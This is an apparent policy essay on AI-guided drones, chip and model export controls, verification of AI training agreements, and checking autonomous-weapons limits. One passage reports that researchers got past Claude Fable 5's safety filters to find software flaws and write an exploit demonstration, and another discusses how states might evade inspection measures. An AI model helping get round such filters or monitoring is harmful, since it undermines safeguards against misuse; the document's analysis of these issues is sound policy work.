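Chinese companies have built strong models despite the chip shortage. Their models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. Developers have made more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Downloads measure popularity rather than ability, and free models attract more of them. The best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones.

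It is hard to say how much of that gap comes from export controls. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have also complained of shortages. They would benefit from looser rules, but they also have reason not to admit weakness to investors, so the complaints are probably sincere. The American Action Forum compares the controls with the West's during the Cold War, which delayed the Soviet bloc's access to technology but did not prevent it.

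A delay of a few months could matter in a race to build the most capable model, but it matters much less for a weapon that can use last year's model or one from 2020.

### A training run and a drone flight

Drones do not need anything close to a frontier model. Training a frontier model takes roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, based on outside analysts' estimate for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. The largest runs today are probably bigger, which would widen the gap between frontier models and the models drones need.

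The small version of YOLOv5, the object detector that Russia's V2U drone reportedly runs, needs about 16.5 billion operations to examine one image. At 30 images a second, a drone needs

16.5 × 10⁹ × 30 ≈ 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second.

A 40 km drone flight lasts about 24 minutes and takes about 7 × 10¹⁴ operations. The frontier training run takes as much computation as 700 billion of these flights. Ukraine hoped to procure 4.5 million drones in 2025. If that many drones flew once each every year, they would take more than 150,000 years to use as much computation as the training run.

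The processor on an Orange Pi 5 is rated at up to six trillion operations a second for AI work, about 12 times what the detector needs. Its TPP, the American measure, is 48 with eight-bit operations, and the H200's is 330 times as high.

A drone's detector also has to be trained, but this takes little computation too. Suppose that engineers train the same small network on five million frames of combat footage, the size of Ukraine's collection, and pass through all of it 100 times. Training costs about three times as much computation per image as use does, because the program also has to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is

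5 × 10⁶ × 100 × 3 × 16.5 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations.

An H200 rarely reaches its rated speed in training, so the table below assumes a more realistic 300 trillion operations a second.

| Task | Operations | Time on H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | 5 × 10²⁶ | About six months on 100,000 chips |
| Train a drone's detector | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | About a day on one chip |
| Run the detector for one flight | 7 × 10¹⁴ | Between two and three seconds on one chip |

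These figures show that the November rule can restrict training of the frontier model but not of the drone's detector. A Chinese company that rented 757 H200s, just under the threshold, would need about 70 years to train the frontier model. It could train the detector in about two minutes if it could split the work perfectly, though in practice loading the images would take longer than the computation.

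A threshold low enough to cover training the detector would have to cover individual chips, including those in gaming computers, which can train it in a few days. A limit on data centres therefore does not meet the necessity condition for guided drones. The scarce input in training their software is good footage, which is why companies are seeking access to Ukraine's data.

### Which military uses depend on data-centre chips

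The November rule lists several dangers: weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disruption, algorithmic theft, and disinformation. These depend on large clusters to very different degrees.

| Military use | What it needs | Could a chip limit affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding a drone to its target | A small board on the drone | No |
| Training a drone's detector | One good chip, or a gaming computer | No |
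| Searching drone and satellite video for targets | Many chips running continuously | Yes, by limiting how much footage is searched |
| Using large models for planning and intelligence work | Thousands of chips to train a model, far fewer to run it | Training, yes; use, only partly |
| Finding flaws in an enemy's software with large models | As above, plus many copies running at once for a broad search | Yes, mainly by limiting its scale |

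Ukraine's Delta system, which runs its heavier video analysis only on the hardest footage, is an example of the third row. More chips would let such a system monitor more of the front at once, which could lead to more strikes even though no weapon carries a data-centre chip.

Export controls reduce an army's supply of chips proportionally less than they reduce its country's supply. If China has 2.7 million H100-equivalents, 1 per cent would give its armed forces 27,000, enough for a very large amount of video analysis. A government that considers such work vital can take chips from companies that make chatbots. Controls on the total supply therefore affect civilian developers first, and affect the army mainly when it depends on models those developers build.

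The largest military effect would probably be on capabilities that need frontier models. An army could still download an open-weight model, but it would have to accept that model's limits. Large models could also help improve small ones, for instance by labelling footage for a drone's detector, though people can do the same work more slowly.

### Monitoring training by agreement

Export controls are meant to keep China from matching American capabilities, whereas an agreement would require proof that both countries were following the same limits. Baker compares verifying this with nuclear inspections and concludes that it could be manageable for models that take thousands of specialised chips to train, if governments prepare well in advance.

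Baker considers secrecy, cost and the lack of precedent as obstacles. States would have to disclose where their data centres are, but nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and the superpowers disclosed their nuclear bases. Rough calculations suggest that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. As for precedent, the strongest nuclear inspections grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. A limited system for AI chips could likewise give inspectors experience and legal powers to build on.

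This optimism depends on inspectors being able to check what a chip had done without seeing a company's model or data, and the technology for that did not exist in 2023, when Baker wrote. The comparison also assumes that ordinary chips offer no way around the rules. One of Baker's examples is a requirement that large models in autonomous weapons be trained to be harder to fool, but most models now used on drones would be too small for it to cover.

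*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out how such inspections might work. It covers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that operators had described their declared work accurately, and that nobody was doing undeclared work in a known or hidden data centre. The study proposes six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle expose a violation on its own.

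| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | The chip keeps traces of its work for confidential analysis | A state may not trust a rival's chips, and technical problems remain |
| Network taps | A device reads the data that passes between chips and looks for work that was not declared | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters measure power use and other signals, and trusted computers repeat part of the declared work | Needs new methods and separate secure computers |
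| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications reveal violations | Other countries find the evidence hard to check |

The third layer is similar to nuclear accounting. Power readings indicate roughly how much work a data centre did, and the declared training runs should add up to the same amount. If a cluster of 100,000 chips ran for six months and the operator could explain only 90 per cent of its work, the missing tenth would be 5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than outside analysts think OpenAI used to train GPT-4. A small percentage error could therefore hide a powerful model, just as an error of 1 per cent at a large reprocessing plant could hide several bombs'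 worth of plutonium.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin fairly soon because they need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The monitoring methods that are ready now therefore resemble those that exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, where a defector mattered more than any instrument.

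### Daley's warning about better monitoring

Better instruments may not be enough to get rival countries to agree to monitoring. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare any training run above a certain size before starting it. Each would get warning of the other's progress, and both could continue developing AI. This would appeal to both only if neither expected a short lead to become permanent, because a country that expected to secure a permanent lead would gain little from warning its rival.

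Checking the declarations could reveal much more than whether they are accurate. Records of chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outages might show how reliable a country's computing supply is. Even a narrow report could expose when a new model was due if it were combined with satellite images and data on hiring and power use. A state also has to worry about what future AI systems could extract from records it hands over today.

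Daley describes a loop that can begin when a state that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Better analysis can reduce the doubt, but it also makes the same data more useful to spies, so the state restricts access further. Opponents at home point to the remaining doubt and demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying again. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not figures from seismologists, and the treaty that followed left out underground tests.

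Better monitoring can also make agreement easier. Satellites, for example, helped make the SALT agreements possible. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis reduces the access inspectors need to catch cheating, but increases what they learn from any access they get. The room for agreement narrows only if the second effect is larger. Daley gives good reasons to expect that it sometimes will be, but does not measure either effect.

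Satellite images are less useful for monitoring AI training than for monitoring missiles. A silo in an image is close to proof of a missile, but an image of a data centre doesn't show whether it is training a targeting model or recommending videos. To find out, a monitor has to examine the computing work more closely.

Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that a monitoring channel should reveal whether a state is complying and as little else as possible, and that the inspected state should be able to check what information was released. The neutron detector that distinguished Soviet missiles nearly met this standard. Researchers have shown ways to limit leaks in a few narrow tasks, but Daley accepts that nobody knows whether they would work against a hostile state. Inspectors also need to detect a forbidden training run before the developer has trained and copied the model, or the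 other side will learn of it too late for the discovery to serve as a warning.

### Where the likeness breaks down

Fissile material goes into the bomb itself, whereas the chips that train a targeting model stay in the data centre and the weapon carries only a copy of the trained model. Each additional bomb might need another eight kilograms of plutonium, but the model can be copied to more weapons without further training. Nuclear inspectors can return a year later and weigh the material that is left. Inspectors who count chips have to catch the forbidden use while it is happening, because training does not use the chips up.

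Chips can also serve a user in another country. A government that wants enriched uranium has to import it or make it at home, but a company in Beijing can train a model in Malaysia without moving anything except data. The November rule is an attempt to regulate the user of the chips rather than the chips themselves, and it has no real counterpart in nuclear safeguards.

The amount of computation that matters also keeps changing. A bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did in 1945, but Egan reports that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability halves about every eight months. A fixed threshold would let through more powerful models each year. It would also catch more ordinary businesses, because the computing power added by new AI chips is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. Daley notes that a finished model can gain new abilities by using more computation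 on each answer, so a limit on training runs would miss those gains.

Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect. A uranium stockpile from the 1980s is still usable in a bomb, but a smuggled chip falls behind newer ones within a few years and eventually fails. A country that relies on smuggled chips has to keep replacing them, which gives investigators repeated chances to catch it and suppliers lasting influence. That influence will fade if Huawei and China's memory makers catch up.

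For frontier models, advanced chips currently meet the conditions of necessity and scarcity fairly well, and they meet the function condition better than any drone part does. They do badly on distinguishability, since the same cluster can serve a shop, a laboratory and an army on the same day. For the weapons Russia and Ukraine are using now, they fail on necessity, because one chip and a day's work are enough.

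## Export controls on software and AI models

Training a drone's detector takes one chip and about a day, so a government that wants to keep the detector from an enemy has to control the trained model file. The United States tried this with encryption programs in the 1990s, then with hacking tools and image-analysis software. In 2025 and 2026 it turned to large AI models.

### Encryption in the 1990s

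Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the State Department classed most of it as a munition, under the same export rules as tanks and missiles. Strong encryption abroad would have made it harder for American intelligence agencies to read foreign communications.

Companies could usually export an encryption program only if its keys were no more than 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer that tries a million a second needs at most 13 days to find the right key, and 300 such computers need about an hour. The 128-bit keys that American customers could buy have 2⁸⁸ times as many values, far too many to search. Netscape, the leading browser maker of the mid-1990s, therefore offered a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad.

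Individuals were harder to control. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with long keys. Other people posted it online, and users abroad soon had copies. Federal authorities spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, by which time people all over the world were using PGP.

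The rules also required a licence to export a program on a disk but not the same program on paper, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (9th Cir. 1999). In 1997 volunteers took more than 6,000 pages of printed code for a new version of PGP to Europe, scanned them and turned the code back into a working program.

The ruling came from a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, who had devised an encryption method as a doctoral student at Berkeley and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him that he needed a licence for the program, for a plain-English description of it and, at first, for his academic paper. He sued in 1995. The Commerce Department took over export controls on civilian encryption the next year, and its rules counted posting a program on a website that foreigners could reach as exporting it. Unlike other software, encryption software needed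 a licence even if it was already public or foreign companies already offered it.

In May 1999 two of the three judges found the rules unconstitutional. They held that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the rules gave officials unlimited discretion over who could publish it. The court withdrew the decision later that year, according to The IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, so it no longer stood as a precedent. The government changed the rules in January 2000, before a larger panel of judges could rule. Companies could now sell consumer encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. Programmers could post open source code if they notified the government.

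The controls had worked on companies with foreign sales to lose, so for several years most people outside North America who bought an American browser got weak encryption. But the controls did not stop volunteers from giving software away, and by the late 1990s foreign companies were selling strong encryption too. In 2015, after the rules had ended, researchers found that many web servers still accepted the old export-grade keys and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

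### Hacking tools

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to export controls aimed at "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's commands. European companies had sold such spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The controls covered the systems that build, deliver and command the spyware, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They did not cover the spyware on a victim's phone, because a victim who carried the phone across a border would have become an exporter.

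Security researchers objected when the United States proposed its own version in 2015. To get a flaw fixed, a researcher often has to send the software's maker a working demonstration of the attack. The proposal could have required a licence to send one abroad, and criminals might have exploited the flaw while officials considered the application. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal uncertainty.

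The United States dropped its proposal and asked the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt people who report flaws or respond to attacks, and an American rule with similar exceptions took effect in 2022. The revised rules covered much the same tools but depended more on what the exporter was doing with them.

Spyware continued to spread, partly because governments approved the sales. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and did not revoke it until the following year. Israel is not a Wassenaar member but has similar control lists. It licensed sales of NSO Group's Pegasus, which later turned up on journalists' phones.

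Software also spread through theft. In July 2015 someone broke into the spyware company Hacking Team and published about 400 gigabytes of its files, including source code. Within days criminals were using one of its attacks on Adobe's Flash software. The company could cut off a government that misused its product, because spyware needs regular updates and a working link to its operators, but it could not stop people from using the published code.

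### Software for satellite images

The next control came closer to weapons. In January 2020 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for certain programs that learn to recognise objects in satellite images. The licence applied to exports to every country except Canada, but only if the program did all of the following:

- gave the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses;
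- adjusted the marked samples to a common scale, colour and rotation;
- trained a neural network on the samples;
- used the trained network to find matching objects in new images.

An army could build a target detector this way. But the control did not cover programs without a graphical interface or free software that anyone could download. The main ingredients for a detector were already public. In 2018 the American intelligence agency responsible for mapping helped publish xView, a collection of satellite images with about a million labelled objects, so that outside researchers could train better detectors.

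The department used a temporary category that covers an item for a year while officials ask allies to adopt the same control. The department can normally renew the listing twice. Those three years ended in January 2023, and the Wassenaar Arrangement never adopted the control, so the control bound American exporters at most.

Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls* that before controlling an emerging technology, American officials must by law consider how far other countries have developed it, how a control would affect American developers, and how well it would limit the technology's spread. She argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, which is why the department has written so few.

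### The January 2025 rule on model weights

The Biden administration's diffusion rule was the first to put model weights on the American control list. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. That is about four million times the computation needed to train a drone's detector. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most foreign recipients, with exceptions for firms from close partner countries.

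Developers could still publish the weights of an open-weight model without a licence. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. If the best open-weight model had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and ability depended only on computation, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would have needed no licence, even though it was over the threshold. This exemption made sense, because a buyer who was denied the closed model could have downloaded a better one. But it also meant that a Chinese company could have removed the controls on American closed models by publishing a stronger open-weight model.

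Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that the rule would have "stifled American innovation". The control on weights therefore never operated. Thirteen months later, the administration imposed a much broader control on two models.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic, an American AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, with different safeguards. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work. Fable, the public version, had extra filters to block dangerous requests.

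Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the White House's former AI adviser David Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused.

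On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department. Such a letter tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department can issue these letters without publishing them or consulting anyone first, and it had often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

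The letter required a licence for any transfer of either model to any foreign person, anywhere. The requirement covered foreign engineers at Anthropic's American offices, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the filters. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could not block only the users it had to and turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. A website can often estimate where a visitor is, but location does not distinguish a Canadian in Chicago from an American next door. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow bypass.

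Anthropic also argued that the bypass gave nobody a new ability. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. It also reports that every model tested could write the one demonstration attack, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its Kimi models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if the finding is right, withdrawing Fable could not have kept that particular ability from China.

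The government's worry was easier to defend if it concerned future bypasses rather than the existing one. Since Fable and Mythos shared the same underlying model, a better bypass might have given any user Mythos's full abilities. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a method that unlocked a wide range of them. The dispute resembled the earlier one over hacking tools because, according to Anthropic, the existing bypass amounted to asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day.

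The controls ended in stages. On 26 June a second letter let selected American organisations use Mythos again and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on it. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, although it also blocked harmless requests more often.

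The company also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to reimpose the controls. In August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for reviewing new models but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes the framework as voluntary in name only.

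### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export law covers information as well as goods, but Anthropic had not sent its users the model. Users typed questions and received answers. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been controlling.

| Possible export | Foreigners affected | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Employees who can reach the files | Ordinary users never receive them |
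| The answers | Users who obtain controlled information | Someone has to judge each answer |
| Access to the model | Every foreign user | Officials had long treated remote use of software as outside the rules |

The government has the strongest case on weights, because giving them to a foreign engineer is much like handing over a blueprint.

Export controls could in principle lawfully cover the answers AI models give, but applying them would be very hard. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test by the Law Reform Institute of models from four American developers. In response to plain questions, with no attempt to bypass safeguards, every model produced information in at least one weapons category that would probably need a licence. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right. An expert can need hours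 to decide whether a single document is controlled, and the decision also depends on the reader's nationality, which a model cannot reliably detect.

The letter seems to have treated access as the export, which is the weakest of the three positions. The department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked power over such use.

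According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the government might reply that access to a model could amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because users can ask it a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers, a method called distillation. But a skilled engineer can also partly turn a compiled program back into source code, and the rules do not treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay argues there is no reason to treat distillation more strictly.

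Using the military intelligence rule was also odd, because that rule concerns particular countries and the letter applied to every country. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, from Just Security, calls the order's breadth unprecedented but describes "is informed" letters as routine.

Other lawyers were more sympathetic to the order. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that it is prudent to stop a possible leak before arguing about the details. Courts also tend to defer to the government on national security, so the order might have survived a challenge even though the government's reading of the rules looks strained.

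Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government. Legion had developers in Canada who lost access, according to *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026). It argued, among other things, that the models and their answers were "informational materials", which a different trade law protects from government bans. Bernstein's free-speech argument would be hard to extend to weights, since nobody can read billions of weights for the ideas in them the way programmers read source code. It would fit a model's written answers better. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which left little for a court to stop.

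### Hosted models and released files

Whatever its legal merits, the order took both models offline worldwide within hours. Every authorised copy ran on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. A company that hosts a model can also monitor how customers use it, change the model's behaviour and close individual accounts. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this with a fighter aircraft, which is largely fixed after delivery.

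None of this is possible once a developer has published the weights. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released one of its most capable models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it as long as they keep the copyright notice. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI* describes this as a right to run the model forever. Z.ai or the Chinese government could later take the file off Z.ai's website, but could not delete the copies on other people's computers. Anyone with a copy can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

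A large open-weight model still needs expensive hardware to run. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. This fits on a cheap disk, but running the model at a useful speed takes a server with several AI chips. Export controls on chips can therefore limit how many copies a country runs at once. A drone's object detector is far smaller. The small version of YOLOv5, for example, takes up about 14 megabytes.

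As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best closed models. Assuming the gap is six months, an ability that first appeared in Fable in June could be free to download by December. In that case, even a perfectly enforced ban on foreign access would have denied it to other countries for only half a year. The same ban would be much more valuable if the gap were two years.

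Hosting is also less secure than the June shutdown might suggest. A spy can steal a model's weights, and a rival can use distillation to copy some of its abilities without seeing the weights. Frequent shutdowns would encourage customers to leave. Some European lawmakers called the June order a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI.

An army would have even more reason to avoid depending on a foreign host. Drones carry their models on board because jamming can cut their connection, but a headquarters could use a hosted model to search intelligence or plan operations. *Mind the Gap* argues that the debate about dangerous uses of general-purpose AI has focused on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected surveillance and targeting. An American company could cut off a foreign headquarters that used its model, but the headquarters could switch to an open-weight model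 that was some months behind.

### How falling costs wear down a control

Even if nobody steals or copies a closed model, it does not stay exclusive, because other developers learn to build equivalent models and the cost of doing so falls. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models how each actor, such as a government, company or criminal group, compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, and a government that wants to limit access to a trusted few has to hold back more of them. The control therefore weakens even if its rules stay the same, and the work may eventually exceed what the government can sustain.

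A simple example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a capability costs $100 million to reproduce at first, and only five actors, all trusted, would pay that much. Suppose the number willing to pay doubles every year as the cost falls, and the government can hold back at most 75 untrusted actors. These figures are all assumptions, but the rate at which the cost falls is based on Egan's estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months.

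| Time | Cost to reproduce | Actors willing to pay | Untrusted actors to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 million | 5 | 0 |
| 2 years | $12.5 million | 20 | 15 |
| 4 years | $1.6 million | 80 | 75 |
| 6 years | $195,000 | 320 | 315 |

The government reaches its limit after four years. An export control that makes the capability more expensive for untrusted actors would postpone this. If it multiplies their cost by *m*, the delay is

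*D* = 8 × log₂ *m* months.

Doubling the cost therefore adds eight months of delay, and multiplying it by eight adds two years. Even a hundredfold increase would add less than four and a half years. If the government doubled the number of actors it could hold back, it would gain about one year.

Sytsma similarly argues that export controls and rules on cloud access can delay the spread of a capability but may not contain it permanently. He recommends enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. For example, a company that hosts a model can check thousands of customers with the same software, whereas investigators have to pursue smugglers case by case. He does not treat failure as inevitable, because policy can influence some of the conditions that lead to it.

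Publishing comparable weights would make the time much shorter. If running the published model costs $10,000, the price in the example immediately drops to a level it would otherwise have taken almost nine years to reach. By then, about 2,300 actors would want the capability. A forecast based on steadily falling costs is therefore too optimistic wherever a capable developer might publish its model's weights.

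Training the detectors used in today's drones already costs so little that further price drops would hardly matter. A day's training on one H200 chip costs $72, assuming the chip rents for $3 an hour and excluding the cost of the footage.

### Whether the inputs to harm stay scarce

Sytsma concludes that governments should use the time they gain to build defences and protect the inputs needed to turn an AI capability into harm, because those inputs may stay scarce after the models become common. This advice probably fits biology best, because someone who has used a model to design a pathogen still has to obtain DNA, and suppliers can screen the order.

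The advice applies less well to drones. Most of their parts are civilian goods, and a shortage of magnets, the scarcest input, would ground manually piloted drones as well as AI-enabled ones.

Explosives look more promising to control because they have fewer civilian uses and most countries already license them. But drones need only modest amounts by military standards, which a country able to fight a long artillery war can obtain. The 4.5 million small attack drones that Ukraine hoped to procure in 2025 would need 4,500 tonnes if each carried one kilogram of explosive. That would fill half a million large artillery shells at about nine kilograms each.

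Explosives are a greater obstacle for a small armed group, which can download object-detection software and buy a quadcopter but has no munitions factory. A determined group can still overcome this obstacle. In 2016 and 2017, Islamic State fighters in Mosul dropped grenades and home-made bombs from commercial drones, though they controlled territory and workshops, which most terrorist groups do not.

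Sytsma's advice about defences applies more easily to drones. Both armies in Ukraine hang nets over supply roads, which can stop a drone whether a pilot or a program is steering it. Nets also work against drones running a model that its developer has already published, which export licences cannot restrict.

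## Checking limits on autonomous weapons

Governments cannot recall a published AI model, but they could agree not to let one choose whom to attack. They have discussed such a rule for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The CCW's seventh review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, ended without a decision to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

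Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count, which, according to Jurist, includes states that are only open to the idea. In October a group of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, had asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting.

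The CCW works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final text. Russia argued that existing laws of war already cover these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. The conference instead asked a group of experts to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The parties will decide whether it will be legally binding only after it is drafted. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement", and a campaigner calling it two more years of delay.

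The new mandate does not settle what the instrument will contain, so no agreed text provides for verification. The CCW has no inspectors of its own either. The working text that governments discussed in 2025 relied on each state to test its own weapons and review whether they were legal.

### The same drone before and after an update

Lamberth and Scharre describe two problems inspectors would face. An autonomous weapon can look the same as one without autonomy, and its owner can change the software after the inspectors leave.

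Suppose a treaty requires a person to approve every attack, and an army has a quadcopter that drops a small bomb. Its program works in four steps:

1. The camera sends an image to the AI model on board.
2. The model marks anything that looks like a military vehicle.
3. The drone sends the marked image to its operator and waits.
4. If the operator approves, the drone drops the bomb.

Inspectors read the program, watch a test flight and find that the drone complies. The next day an engineer removes the wait in step 3, so that the drone attacks whenever the model's confidence score is at least 90 per cent. The camera, processor, radio and weight stay the same, and so does the model. The drone can keep sending images to the operator, so its radio traffic would look much the same.

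If the army has 10,000 of these drones and a technician can update one a minute, 100 technicians can convert the whole fleet in 100 minutes. They can restore the old program just as quickly before the next inspection. A country that has scrapped its missiles needs factories and many months to replace them.

Coe and Vaynman's model shows how much this speed matters. In the earlier example, the cheat had only a 20 per cent chance of success. Suppose instead that an update succeeds 90 per cent of the time and costs nothing, while the deal is still worth 10 and the weapon 50. The cheat's expected gain is then 0.9 × 50 = 45, and its expected loss is at most 10, even if the other side detects every failed attempt. At that success rate, the deal can hold only if the weapon is worth no more than about 11 to the cheat.

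A drone's radio offers some evidence of human control, because a drone with neither a radio nor a control cable cannot receive anyone's approval before it attacks. This is why the missing antennas on the Molniya drones at Zaporizhzhia mattered to investigators. A treaty could require every armed drone to have a control link, and wreckage would then reveal some violations. But a link does not prove that anyone used it, and the updated quadcopter would meet this requirement.

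### Opening the software to inspectors

Lamberth and Scharre suggest four responses: intrusive inspections, limits on physical features that outsiders can see, rules on observable behaviour, and limits on computing hardware.

Intrusive inspections would let outsiders examine the software itself, but this transparency could weaken security, because a rival who studies a targeting program may learn which vehicles it fails to recognise and how to disguise others. Lamberth and Scharre hope future tools will be able to check how a program behaves without revealing anything else about it.

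Such tools would still leave the problem of software updates. A device on each weapon could alert inspectors to any change in the software, but armies also update software for ordinary reasons, probably most urgently when they expect to fight. An alert just before a conflict could convince a rival that the other side was breaking the treaty when it had only fixed a fault. Lamberth and Scharre consider inspections a weak option until states can deal with fast updates across many weapons.

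### Banning every armed small drone

Inspectors can check limits on a weapon's physical features without examining its software. If governments fear swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all armed small drones, including those that a pilot steers by hand. Inspectors would not have to determine how autonomous a drone was, and a photograph of a small drone carrying a bomb would be evidence of a violation.

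Several Cold War treaties took this approach. The INF Treaty banned land-based missiles of certain ranges whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads, although nuclear war was the main worry. A ban on the nuclear versions alone would have required inspectors to determine which kind of warhead each missile carried. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty. They could accept the loss of the conventional versions partly because they kept similar missiles on ships and aircraft.

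That loss mattered more as other countries armed. China, which had not signed the treaty, built a large force of conventional missiles in the banned range. When the United States withdrew in 2019, it accused Russia of violating the treaty, but American officials also cited China's missiles.

An army would lose much more under a ban on all armed small drones. The table below uses the earlier rough hit rates of 15 per cent for hand-flown drones and 75 per cent for guided ones. It assumes that an army has 1,000 drones and, under a ban on AI guidance alone, would fly all of them by hand.

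| Drones with AI guidance | Hits without a ban | Hits lost under a ban on guidance | Hits lost under a ban on all armed small drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 210 | 60 | 210 |
| 500 | 450 | 300 | 450 |
| 1,000 | 750 | 600 | 750 |

When few drones have guidance, the army would give up three and a half times as many hits under the ban that is easier to check as under the narrower one. Once every drone has guidance, it would give up only a quarter more. But the number of hits given up under the easier-to-check ban would have risen from 210 to 750, so the army would have a stronger reason to reject either ban.

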